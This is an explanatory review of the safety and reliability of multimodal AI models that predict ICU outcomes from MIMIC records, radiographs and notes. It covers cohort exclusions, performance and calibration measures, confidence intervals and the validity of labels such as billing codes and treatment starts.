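# Safety and reliability of multimodal AI for clinical prediction in critical care

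## What the models predict, from which data, and how they are scored

Multimodal clinical prediction models estimate the probability of a medical outcome from two or more kinds of patient data, such as images, measurements and text. In intensive care, the outcome may be death, a diagnosis, a long stay or the need for a ventilator. Intensive care units (ICUs) treat patients who have, or may soon have, life-threatening organ failure. Staff monitor patients continuously and support failing organs with machines and drugs. More than five million people enter ICUs in the United States each year, and average death rates for adults there range from 10% to 29%, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

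The review covers 86 studies published between 2010 and April 2025, 73 of them in the last five years of that span. In 79 of the 86, the researchers used only past records, so the patients' outcomes were already recorded when the researchers trained their models, and no clinician acted on a prediction.

### An intensive care stay as data

Each kind of input data is called a modality. Nearly every study uses the structured record, which is the coded and numeric part of the electronic health record (EHR): vital signs, laboratory values, medications and demographics. ICU nurses typically chart heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation about once an hour, and more often when a patient is unstable. Blood test results usually come back once or a few times a day and can reveal failing kidneys, infection or a poor oxygen supply to the tissues. Age, sex and other demographics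 enter the record once, at admission.

The spacing of these measurements is also informative, because staff measure more often when they are worried or when a treatment requires it. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) plots the stay of a patient who came to the ICU after a cardiac arrest. Temperature readings are frequent at the start, when staff were controlling the patient's body temperature, and less frequent afterwards.

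Most models need measurements at regular time intervals, so researchers first have to convert the patient record to that format. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, did this for CareBench, a benchmark (a shared dataset with a fixed scoring procedure) for models that combine patient records with chest radiographs. They placed the measurements on an hourly grid and filled each gap with the patient's last known value, or with a median if there was no earlier value. For each measurement, they also added a column that marks whether staff took it in that hour. Without this column, a model cannot distinguish a new blood pressure reading from one carried forward overnight.

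Chest radiographs are taken far less regularly, with some patients having one every day and others none. Clinicians use them to identify heart and lung disease and to check the position of tubes, pacemakers and the catheters that run into large veins. The charted numbers show much of this only indirectly. ICU patients are often too ill to stand in front of a detector, so staff bring a portable machine to the bed and take an anterior-posterior (AP) image, in which the beam passes from front to back. Image quality is worse when the patient cannot sit upright. A single radiograph can show fluid in the lungs, but clinicians need a second image, or hours of charted oxygen readings, to tell whether the fluid is building up or clearing.

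The remaining common modality is text, which includes the report a radiologist dictates on each imaging study and the notes doctors and nurses write on the patient's progress. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues explain in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (2019) that the radiologist, while dictating, can read a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and a list of earlier imaging. A model given the report therefore receives some of the clinicians' reasoning as well as a description of the image.

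Of the 86 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 80 used structured records, 54 used text, 28 used images (mostly radiographs) and 16 used waveforms such as continuous electrocardiograms. The most common pairing was records with text, in 46 studies. Sixteen paired records with images, and only six combined records, images and text.

### The MIMIC databases

Much of this research uses data from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publish the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), a family of databases that researchers anywhere can use after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement.

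MIMIC-IV holds the structured records. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024) covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an ICU between 2008 and 2022, and includes 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 of them. Its "hosp" module contains laboratory results, prescriptions, microbiology and billing codes from the whole hospital. Its "icu" module contains bedside documentation from the ICU, including vital signs, infusions, urine output and procedures. The dataset has laboratory results for the whole hospital stay but frequent vital signs only for the patient's time in the ICU. Many published models, including CareBench's, use the earlier version 2.2, which has 73,181 ICU stays. The average age in those stays was 64.7 years, and the patient died in hospital in 11.6% of them.

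The radiographs are in a separate database, MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients. About a third are portable AP images. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database*) searched for everyone who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all the chest radiographs of those people from the same years. Each study has one written report and one or more images.

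Text comes from MIMIC-IV-Note, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) but no daily progress notes or nursing notes. A discharge summary recounts the whole hospital stay and lists the final diagnoses, so most of it does not exist yet while the patient is in the ICU.

Researchers join these databases by matching patients on subject_id, an identifier that is the same in all three, and then matching their records by date. To protect privacy, the curators moved every date into the future by a random number of days, but they used a single shift for each patient, so the intervals between that patient's events stay the same. If MIMIC-IV records an admission on 1 January 2105 and a discharge on 3 January, and MIMIC-CXR has a radiograph of the same patient from 2 January, the radiograph belongs to that admission.

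Johnson and colleagues warn that linking databases also leaves a non-random sample of patients, because MIMIC-IV covers more patients than the databases that link to it. MIMIC-CXR has no images for patients who entered the ICU straight from an operating theatre and never had a chest radiograph in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. It also has none for patients from 2019, even if staff took an image every morning. A missing radiograph in the linked data can thus mean that nobody ordered one or that the curators did not collect it.

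### The prediction tasks

Predicting death in hospital is the standard task. Yang and colleagues found it in 44 of the 86 studies they reviewed, followed by length of stay in 13, diagnosis in 10 and phenotyping in 7. CareBench includes three of these four tasks. For mortality, the model receives data from the first 48 hours in the ICU and outputs the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. The 48-hour mark is the prediction time, and the model may not use any later information.

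Phenotyping means predicting which conditions from a fixed list a patient has during the stay. CareBench lists 25 conditions, including pneumonia, heart failure, sepsis and chronic kidney disease, and the model gives a separate probability for each. The recorded answers, or labels, come from diagnosis codes that the hospital assigned for billing. For length of stay, the model predicts which of seven intervals each patient's stay falls into, from 2–3 days to more than 14 days.

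Other benchmarks add tasks closer to minute-by-minute care. MedMod (Elsharief, Shurrab and colleagues, 2025) also uses MIMIC records and radiographs, and its tasks include predicting radiological findings and decompensation, a rapid worsening usually measured in benchmarks as death within the next 24 hours. Some researchers predict the start of a treatment, such as a ventilator or dialysis. These predictions give staff time to prepare, but they are rare. Yang and colleagues found only four studies that tied a prediction to a specific intervention. Forecasts of death or a long stay are easy to score, but it is much less clear what a doctor should do differently in response.

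### Training, validation and test patients

Researchers divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose among versions of the model, for instance different network sizes, and keep the test set aside for a final measurement. A model can fit accidents of its training data that will never recur, so its score on the training set is nearly always too good. The validation score is somewhat too good as well, because the researchers picked the version that did best on it. (The term "external validation" has a different sense: a test of a finished model on patients from an institution that supplied no training data.)

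Training and test sets have to be split by patient, not by stay. MIMIC-IV has about 1.4 ICU stays per ICU patient, and MIMIC-CXR has about 3.5 imaging studies per patient. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of stays to training and 20% to testing, a patient with two stays has a 32% chance of appearing in both sets. The two stays share chronic diseases, anatomy and perhaps a pacemaker on the radiograph. A network that has fitted those details can use them to score well on the test stay, but they would not help it with a new patient. This is a form of leakage, in which the model receives information during training or testing that it would not have in real use.

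Yin and colleagues split their data by patient. When databases are linked, each patient must be on the same side of the split in all of them. Otherwise, an image network may be trained on MIMIC-CXR radiographs from a patient who is later placed in a MIMIC-IV test set. *ProbMED* (2025), a model trained on MIMIC's radiographs, electrocardiograms and heart ultrasounds, avoids this by using one patient-level split for all the datasets. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, a processed version of the radiographs, comes with a standard split that different teams can share. Yang and colleagues report that 58 of their 86 studies split the data randomly and five did not state a method. The word "random" alone does not show whether the researchers shuffled patients or stays.

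### Measures of performance

A model outputs a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Each prediction then has one of four possible results. For example, in 1,000 ICU stays with 100 deaths, close to the rate in MIMIC-IV, a model that triggers an alarm for 80% of the patients who die and none for 80% of the survivors would produce 80 correct alarms, 20 missed deaths, 180 false alarms and 720 survivors with no alarm.

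| | Died (100) | Survived (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (260) | 80 true alarms | 180 false alarms |
| No alarm (740) | 20 missed deaths | 720 correct silences |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and a model's alarm sounds for 80 of them and for 180 of the 900 survivors. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alarm sounds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it does not sound, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 260, or 31%. More than two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, because survivors outnumber deaths nine to one.

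Of these measures, positive predictive value best reflects what a nurse experiences, because nobody knows the outcome when the alarm sounds. It also varies between wards because it depends on the death rate. Across all hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, the death rate is 2.1%, and only about 8% of alarms would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the model in the table is correct for 800 of 1,000 stays, while a program that never sounded an alarm would be correct for 900.

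Two measures summarise performance over all possible thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome, which is 0.10 in the example.

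The same predictions can score very differently on AUROC and AUPRC. In CareBench, a neural network that received only structured records scored an AUROC of 0.821 and an AUPRC of 0.447 for predicting death. The lower AUPRC does not mean that the model failed, because AUPRC depends on the cohort's death rate. AUPRC values from cohorts with different death rates are therefore not comparable.

Statisticians disagree about whether AUROC or AUPRC is the better measure when the outcome is rare. *A general mixture loss function to optimize a personalized predictive model* takes the common position that AUPRC is better. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compared 32 measures and reject that position, seeing no grounds for calling AUROC misleading with rare outcomes. In their view, AUPRC ignores the patients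 whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, and it mixes how well the model ranks patients with how serious each error is. Their objection is sound as far as ranking goes, but a hospital that wants to know how many false alarms to expect can't learn this from AUROC or AUPRC. It needs the positive predictive value at the threshold it plans to use.

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the predictions. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would change neither score, though a patient at 60% risk would then appear to be at 0.6%. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, therefore needs separate measures.

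The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival. Lower scores are better. A model that predicted 10% for everyone in the example would score 0.09, so a useful model must score lower than that. The score reflects both ranking and calibration.

Expected calibration error measures only how closely predicted risks match observed rates. The researcher groups patients by predicted risk, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of death for 900 of 1,000 stays, of which 63 end in death (7%), and 60% for the other 100, of which 37 do. The gaps are 2 and 23 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.23, or about 0.04. The error is small even though the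 model greatly overestimates risk for the sickest patients. It also depends on where the researcher draws the group boundaries and doesn't show whether the model predicts too high or too low, which is why Van Calster and colleagues recommend a plot of predicted against observed risk. Good calibration is also not enough by itself, because a model that predicts the overall death rate of 10% for everyone has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

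None of these measures accounts for the consequences of errors. Van Calster and colleagues recommend adding net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true ones after weighting the false alarms according to the risk threshold. A hospital that sounds an alarm at 10% predicted risk implicitly accepts nine false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm counts for one ninth. If the alarms in the table came from that threshold, the net benefit would be 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06, equivalent to 60 correct alarms per 1,000 stays with no false ones. Sounding the alarm for every patient or for none would score zero.

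They also warn against F1, a combination of precision and recall that CareBench and many other studies report. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of their criteria, because a model with the true probabilities does not necessarily get the best score and the measure does not clearly account for the consequences of errors.

### What a wrong prediction can do

A missed deterioration can leave a patient without the review or treatment that would have helped. A needless alarm takes staff away from other patients and may lead to tests or drugs that carry risks, and staff who hear many needless alarms learn to ignore the true ones. Van Calster and colleagues note that the two errors are almost never equally important in medicine and that a miss is typically worse. The right threshold therefore depends on the decision that follows the alarm, not on a statistical formula.

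The harm from misplaced confidence is less visible. In the calibration example, a doctor who sees a 60% predicted risk of death might discuss withdrawing treatment with the family, although 63 of 100 such patients survive. If treatment then stops and the patient dies, the death is recorded as a correct prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy and show that a model can worsen patients' outcomes even when its discrimination or calibration is good after deployment.

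Reliability in critical care requires more than a high AUROC. The labels must match the clinical facts they are named after, and the inputs must be available at prediction time. Each added modality should improve on a model without it, and the model should still work for patients who lack that modality. Predicted probabilities must match observed frequencies, both across the whole ward and among patients of different ages, sexes and races. All of this must hold in hospitals that supplied no training data, and clinicians must make better decisions with the model than without it.

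## How benchmark cohorts are assembled and why they shrink

Researchers build a cohort, the set of patients or stays on which they train and test a model, by applying exclusion rules to a database. Yin and colleagues began CareBench with the 73,181 ICU stays in version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV and applied eight rules, which left a full cohort of 26,947 stays. Every stay in it has structured records, but most have no chest radiograph. To form a matched cohort, they kept only the 7,149 stays with a radiograph, about a tenth of the original number.

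| Reason for exclusion | Stays removed | Stays left |
|---|---|---|
| None (all ICU stays) | 0 | 73,181 |
| No diagnosis code | 22 | 73,159 |
| No discharge summary | 980 | 72,179 |
| ICU stay shorter than 6 hours | 972 | 71,207 |
| Hospital admission dated after ICU admission | 381 | 70,826 |
| Hospital admission dated after discharge | 52 | 70,774 |
| Planned or non-urgent admission | 9,783 | 60,991 |
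| Second or later ICU stay in the same hospital admission | 5,709 | 55,282 |
| ICU stay shorter than 48 hours | 28,335 | 26,947 |
| No chest radiograph between 24 hours before and 48 hours after ICU admission | 19,798 | 7,149 |

A stay that breaks several rules counts only under the first. The first five rules mostly deal with incomplete records and impossible dates, and together they remove only 2,407 stays. The sixth limits the cohort to acute illness, so it removes patients admitted to the ICU after planned surgery.

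The seventh rule covers patients who return to the ICU during the same hospital admission. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, report that the same 73,181 stays belong to 50,920 patients and 66,239 hospital admissions, so nearly 7,000 stays are returns within one admission. CareBench keeps only the first ICU stay of each admission, but a patient readmitted to the hospital a year later can still appear in the cohort twice.

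### The minimum stay

The 48-hour rule removes more stays than all the other rules for the full cohort combined. According to Yin and colleagues, the rule excludes short stays because they are often for observation or a step down from intensive care, and because they contain too little data for a reliable prediction. For example, a patient who left after ten hours has no measurements for the remaining 38 hours of the mortality model's input.

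The 48-hour minimum stay for mortality prediction is older than CareBench. *MedFuse* (Hayat, Geras and Shamout, 2022) linked MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-CXR and excluded shorter stays from the mortality task. Its phenotyping task used measurements from the whole stay, so it did not need a minimum. Several later teams reused this processing method. *MedPatch* (Al Jorf and Shamout, 2025) followed it and had 59,344 stays for phenotyping but only 26,226 for mortality, 56% fewer.

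Some of the excluded patients died early. A study by Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day*, gives an idea of how many, because it set no minimum stay. It took the first ICU stay of each of the 65,366 patients in version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV and predicted death in hospital within 30 days from the first six hours of data. Of the 9,806 patients in the test set, 1,042 died within 30 days, 339 of them within the first 48 hours. A 48-hour minimum would have removed those 339, about a third of the deaths.

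Early deaths are still a small part of what the rule removes, because those 339 patients are only 3.5% of the test set. If the rate in CareBench is similar, fewer than one in ten of its 28,335 short stays ended in death. In most of the others, the patient probably improved quickly and moved to an ordinary ward.

Whether these exclusions matter depends on when a hospital would use the model. At 48 hours, staff know who is still in the unit, and patients who have died or left don't need a prediction, so the rule excludes only patients for whom the model would not be used. At admission, nobody knows who will stay for 48 hours, so a CareBench score is weak evidence about a tool for the first few hours, when doctors decide how closely to monitor a patient and whether to call for more help.

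More generally, a rule is safe if staff could apply it using only what they know at prediction time. CareBench's 48-hour minimum meets this condition for a prediction made at 48 hours. The requirements for a diagnosis code and a discharge summary do not, because the hospital produces both after the patient's care has ended. However, these two requirements affect only 1,002 stays.

Requiring a minimum stay also changes a model's score. The records-only model of Ismukhamedova and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.897 on all 9,806 test patients and 0.872 on the 7,729 who stayed at least 24 hours. Patients who die within hours are often obviously ill on arrival, and many who leave the next day are obviously well. Without these easy cases, the remaining patients are more alike and harder to rank. An AUROC gap of 0.02 between two published models may therefore come from their inclusion rules alone.

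Dropping the minimum causes a different problem, because the model's input can then include the hours right up to a patient's death. In the study by Ismukhamedova and colleagues, 369 of the 65,366 stays ended in death at or before the sixth hour. These were 0.6% of the stays but 16.3% of all deaths within 48 hours. The researchers kept them in the main analysis to avoid selecting patients by survival. When they retrained the models without these stays, the AUROC for 30-day death fell only slightly, from 0.897 to 0.890.

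The difficulty grows with the length of the input window. Yu and colleagues use the first 24 hours as input, and the only inclusion rule they state is an age of 18 or over. Under that rule alone, a patient who dies at hour ten would be in the cohort with 14 blank hours, which can give the model evidence that the stay is over.

### Requiring images and text

Requiring a chest radiograph removes 19,798 of the 26,947 stays (73%) in CareBench's full cohort. Some of these patients never had a chest radiograph in the ICU, and many others had one that is not in MIMIC-CXR. MIMIC-CXR's images date from 2011 to 2016, while version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019. If stays were spread evenly over those twelve years, half would fall in years with no images.

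*AgentRx* (Al Jorf and Shamout, 2026), a benchmark that tests large language models on clinical prediction, allows a rough check on how many patients without chest radiographs had any imaging. It also requires a written patient summary for each stay. Al Jorf and Shamout made these from discharge summaries, keeping only the age, sex and medical history that staff would have known before the ICU admission. Of the 4,925 stays in the mortality test set, 4,454 have at least one radiology report from the first 48 hours, but only 1,174 have a chest radiograph. At least 87% of the stays without a radiograph therefore have a report on some kind of imaging. The reports also cover CT, MRI and ultrasound, so these patients may not have had chest radiographs, but it is unlikely that most of them were too well to need imaging.

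The share of stays with a radiograph is similar across benchmarks built from the two databases:

| Benchmark and task | Period of input data | Stays with records | Of these, with a radiograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse, phenotyping (training set) | Whole stay | 42,628 | 7,756 (18%) |
| MedPatch, phenotyping | Whole stay | 59,344 | 10,804 (18%) |
| MedPatch, mortality | First 48 hours | 26,226 | 6,215 (24%) |
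| CareBench, all tasks | First 48 hours | 26,947 | 7,149 (27%) |
| AgentRx, mortality (test set) | First 48 hours | 4,925 | 1,174 (24%) |

The numbers are not fully comparable, because the teams define a matching radiograph differently. Hayat and colleagues accept the last image of the ICU stay, even one from day five, and even for the mortality task. For mortality, MedPatch and AgentRx accept only images from the first 48 hours. CareBench's window opens a day before ICU admission, so it can include images from the emergency department, but Yin and colleagues also write that they restricted the images to the current ICU stay. They use only anteroposterior (AP) images.

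The five tasks in MedMod, the benchmark by Elsharief and colleagues, require different sets of patients. Every case in the radiological findings task must have an image. A decompensation model, which predicts death in the next 24 hours, can start predicting long before hour 48, so its patients don't need a minimum stay of two days. A single cohort size for the whole benchmark would be a poor measure of the evidence behind any one task.

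Requiring text shrinks the sample much less than requiring images, provided the prediction can be made late enough for the text to be available. In MedPatch, 22,626 of the 26,226 mortality stays (86%) have a radiology report from the first 48 hours. Ismukhamedova and colleagues accepted only reports filed by the sixth hour, and just 19.6% of stays had one. Researchers who want several modalities therefore have to choose which patients to lose. A six-hour window keeps nearly all patients, including the short stays that a 48-hour window excludes, but most have only structured records by then.

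Each further modality cuts the sample again. Ismukhamedova and colleagues also used electrocardiograms (ECGs), in the form of the measurements and statements that the recording machine prints. The numbers of test patients with each modality in the first six hours were:

| Available in the first six hours | Patients | Deaths within 30 days | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records | 9,806 | 1,042 | 10.6% |
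| Records and ECG | 2,130 | 197 | 9.2% |
| Records and radiology report | 1,904 | 208 | 10.9% |
| Records, ECG and radiology report | 783 | 66 | 8.4% |

If ECGs and reports occurred independently, about 414 patients would have both. The actual number is nearly twice that, so a patient who gets one early test is more likely to get the other. Because doctors order tests for particular symptoms and suspicions, patients with every modality are not a random sample of the ward. Death rates alone don't show how much these patients differ from the others, since two groups can die at the same rate from very different illnesses.

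CareBench allows a rough comparison of the full and matched cohorts. The same type of network, using only structured records, predicted mortality with an AUROC of 0.867 in the full cohort and 0.821 in the matched cohort. Because it received no images in either case, the gap must come from the change of patients, the smaller training set, or both.

Results on the matched cohort therefore show only how well a model predicts in-hospital death among emergency patients who are still in the ICU after 48 hours and have radiographs in MIMIC-CXR. Accurate predictions are useful for those patients, but they do not show how the model would perform across a whole unit, where some patients have just arrived and others have no image.

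### How precisely a small test set measures a model

A smaller cohort also makes every score less certain. If researchers could repeat a test on a fresh sample of similar patients, the AUROC would come out slightly different each time. The standard error describes the typical size of this variation. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for it in 1982. For a test set with *d* deaths, *s* survivors and an AUROC of *A*, it is:

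SE = √{ [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*d* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*s* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / (*d* × *s*) }

*Q*₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen patients who died both have a higher predicted risk than one randomly chosen survivor. *Q*₂ is the chance that one randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than each of two randomly chosen survivors. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

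A test set of 150 deaths and 1,000 survivors would be about as large as the part of the AgentRx test set with radiographs. If a model's AUROC on it is 0.85, then *A*² is 0.7225, *Q*₁ is 0.739 and *Q*₂ is 0.781. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.13, 2.48 and 58.52, which add up to 61.13. Dividing by 150 × 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.020. The 95% interval is 0.85 ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.81 to 0.89. Competing models often differ in AUROC by only 0.01 or 0.02.

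The width of the interval depends far more on the number of deaths than on the number of survivors. With 150 deaths, increasing the survivors from 1,000 to 10,000 would narrow the interval only from ±0.040 to ±0.039. Halving the width would take about four times as many deaths. For the 783 patients with all three modalities in the study by Ismukhamedova and colleagues, the formula gives about ±0.05 at an AUROC of 0.90, because only 66 of them died.

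Published intervals follow the same pattern. MedPatch reports an interval of about ±0.014 for its records-only mortality model and about ±0.039 for its radiograph-only model. The radiograph model's interval is wider mainly because it has less than a quarter as many patients, although its lower AUROC also widens the interval somewhat.

Al Jorf and Shamout calculated these intervals with the bootstrap, as Hayat and colleagues did in MedFuse. The bootstrap draws a new test set at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this many times, often 1,000, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. If some patients have several stays, the bootstrap should draw patients rather than stays, because two stays by one person carry less information than stays by two people. The Hanley–McNeil formula also assumes independent cases. Ismukhamedova and colleagues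 avoided the problem by using one stay per patient.

When two models score the same patients, researchers can detect a difference in AUROC smaller than the ±0.04 interval around each result. An unusually difficult test set lowers both results, so much of the variation cancels out in the difference. The standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂), where *r* is the correlation between the two AUROCs across repeated samples. In the illustrative test set, the difference would be known to within ±0.056 if the models were tested on separate groups of patients (*r* = 0), and to within ±0.018 if they scored the same patients and *r* were 0.9, which is plausible for models that share most of their inputs.

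In a study by Ismukhamedova and colleagues, a records-only neural network had an AUROC of 0.897 (interval 0.888 to 0.906). Logistic regression, a much simpler model, had an AUROC of 0.884 (0.875 to 0.895) on the same patients. The paired difference was 0.013 (0.008 to 0.017), which is clearly above zero even though the two models' intervals overlap. Papers that report only a separate interval for each model omit the paired difference, which readers need to compare the models.

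Some papers report how much a score varies between training runs of the same model, rather than between samples of patients. CareBench gives the records-only network's AUROC in the matched cohort as 0.821 ± 0.004. The 0.004 is the spread across three training runs with different random seeds, which are the starting numbers for the random steps in training. All three runs use the same test patients, so if those patients happen to be unusually easy to predict, all three scores will be too high. A method with no random steps would have a seed spread of zero, even on a test set of 20 patients. For a matched test set of the illustrative size, the uncertainty from sampling patients is roughly ten times the seed spread in CareBench.

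If one model is better than another, the improvement should be larger than the change from retraining and should hold up when the patients change. Yin and colleagues also use permutation tests, which check whether a difference could arise by chance, to compare multimodal models with the best single-modality model. These tests are better evidence for comparing models than the ± figures.

### Sample sizes and open databases

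Across the 86 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the median sample was 11,425 ICU patients, and the middle half of the studies had between 1,020 and 30,906. If a study of median size kept 20% of its patients for testing and 11.6% of those died, as in MIMIC-IV version 2.2, an AUROC of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03. With 1,020 patients, the test set would contain only about 24 deaths and the interval would be ±0.10. A quarter of the studies were that size or smaller, so it would be hard to distinguish a mediocre mortality model from an excellent one in them.

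Pooling data from several hospitals would help, but few suitable databases are open to researchers. Yang and colleagues found nine among the studies they reviewed:

| Database | Source | Patients | Modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU-CRD | 208 US hospitals | 139,367 | Structured records, short text entries |
| USF-MNPAD-I | Newborns at one Florida hospital | 58 | Structured records, audio, video |
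| I-CARE | Comatose cardiac arrest patients at seven US and European hospitals | 607 | Structured records, brain and heart recordings |
| CoCross | COVID-19 patients at one Greek hospital | 171 | Structured records, radiographs, lung sounds |
| MIMIC-II | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 22,870 | Structured records, notes |
| MIMIC-III | Beth Israel Deaconess | 46,520 | Structured records, notes |
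| MIMIC-III Waveform Matched Subset | Beth Israel Deaconess | 10,282 | Heart, blood pressure and breathing waveforms |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess | 65,379 | Radiographs, radiology reports |
| MIMIC-IV | Beth Israel Deaconess | 50,920 | Structured records, notes |

MIMIC-II is no longer available, and five of the nine databases come from the same hospital. Adding up the patient numbers for those five would count some people more than once, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2008 to 2012 and the waveform subset consists of MIMIC-III patients. eICU-CRD, the largest database from outside that hospital, has no images. Only MIMIC-CXR and CoCross contain radiographs, and CoCross has just 171 patients. Linking MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-CXR is the only way among these nine to study records and radiographs together in thousands of ICU patients, even though the link excludes most of the stays.

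## What the labels measure

Labels are entries in a database, so a high AUROC shows only that a model predicts the entry. Whether it also predicts the clinical fact depends on who made the entry, when and for what purpose. The table ranks the common label types in intensive care from most to least valid.

| Label | Who creates it, and when | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Staff, at the time of death | Patients who die soon after discharge count as survivors |
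| Length of stay | The admissions system, when the patient leaves | Early death and quick recovery look the same; a shortage of ward beds lengthens the stay |
| Treatment started | Clinicians decide and staff chart it, at the bedside | Doctors differ in when they start a treatment, and some patients refuse it |
| Diagnosis from billing codes | Coders, from the chart, after discharge | Many conditions get no code; codes also cover past illness and screening |
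| Finding from a radiology report | A radiologist writes the report; software extracts the finding later | Software misreads "no pneumonia"; radiologists disagree about the image |

Whether radiology reports or billing codes give more reliable labels depends on the condition. For example, software that reads radiology reports labels an enlarged heart fairly reliably, while billing codes miss many cases of sepsis.

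### Deaths and lengths of stay

Hospitals seldom record a death incorrectly, so this label's weakness is mostly in its definition. *LLM4EHR* (2026), a method for combining time series with event records, and CareBench both define it as death before leaving hospital, among patients who stayed at least 48 hours. The label covers the whole hospital stay, so a patient who leaves the ICU on day 3 and dies on an ordinary ward on day 20 counts as a death, although the cause may have nothing to do with the first 48 hours. CareBench keeps only the first ICU stay of each admission, which prevents one death from being counted twice.

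A label for in-hospital mortality counts a patient as a survivor even if they are discharged to a hospice and die there two days later. The discharge destination would identify some of these patients, but MIMIC-IV's tables lack it for many admissions. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used rules and language models to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, and recovered the destination for about 44,000 admissions where it was missing.

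Length of stay is calculated from two timestamps, so it is usually accurate, but it is harder to interpret. In CareBench's seven-interval task, a patient who dies on day 3 and one who recovers by day 3 have the same label. A predicted short stay is therefore useful for planning beds but is weak evidence of how well the patient will do.

### Treatments as labels

The start of a treatment is attractive as a label because it has a precise time in the record, but it also depends on people's decisions. When a patient's blood pressure falls, one doctor may give fluids and wait, while another starts a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Two patients with the same physiology can therefore have different labels. A patient who has refused a ventilator is labeled negative for ventilation no matter how badly their lungs fail.

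The effect is large in *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026), which predicts an outcome labelled cardiovascular deterioration in 54,551 MIMIC-IV stays. It uses structured records, hourly vital signs and radiology reports from the first 24 hours. A stay is positive if staff started a vasopressor or the patient died between hours 24 and 72. Of the 19,665 positive stays, 17,988 (91%) involved a vasopressor and no death in that window, 1,008 involved both, and 669 involved death alone.

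The model's AUROC for the combined outcome almost entirely reflects how well it predicts whether a vasopressor will be prescribed. The AUROC was 0.901 for the combined outcome and 0.904 when the only positive cases were patients who received a vasopressor and survived the window. For patients who died without one, it was 0.777, and at a threshold chosen for this group the model identified 22% of them. The test set contained a fifth of the stays and so only about 130 such deaths, but the uncertainty from the Hanley–McNeil formula is about ±0.05, which is too small to explain the gap.

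Physiology clearly contributes to that prediction, as the lowest systolic blood pressure of the first day had the most influence of any structured feature. The number of measurements and the pattern of missing ones also mattered, and these partly reflect how worried the staff were. Jandoubi and Akhloufi acknowledge that whether a vasopressor is started may depend on differences in ICU practice as well as on how ill the patient is.

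Whether this is a problem depends on the use. The label suits a charge nurse who wants to know how many patients will receive vasopressors tomorrow, because that depends on what clinicians do. It doesn't answer the question of a doctor deciding whether to start the drug, because the model estimates what clinicians in Boston did with similar patients. If they tended to start too late, the model has learned to predict a late start.

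### Diagnoses from billing codes

Hospital coders choose billing codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and benchmarks group them into conditions, such as the 25 phenotypes in *LLM4EHR*. Like the death label, these labels cover the whole hospital stay, so a pneumonia that began on the ward a week after the patient left the ICU still counts as a positive for the ICU stay. This matters especially for CareBench, whose models must predict these conditions from the first 48 hours.

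ICD codes can miss most cases of severe sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared codes from 2015 to 2017 with a review of patients' charts. Only 34.4% of patients with severe sepsis had a code for it, though the code was correct for 83.3% of the patients who had it. Coded patients were also sicker, and 41.9% of them died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all the patients whom the reviewers judged to have severe sepsis. Coding was more accurate for patients treated in an ICU, but still incomplete.

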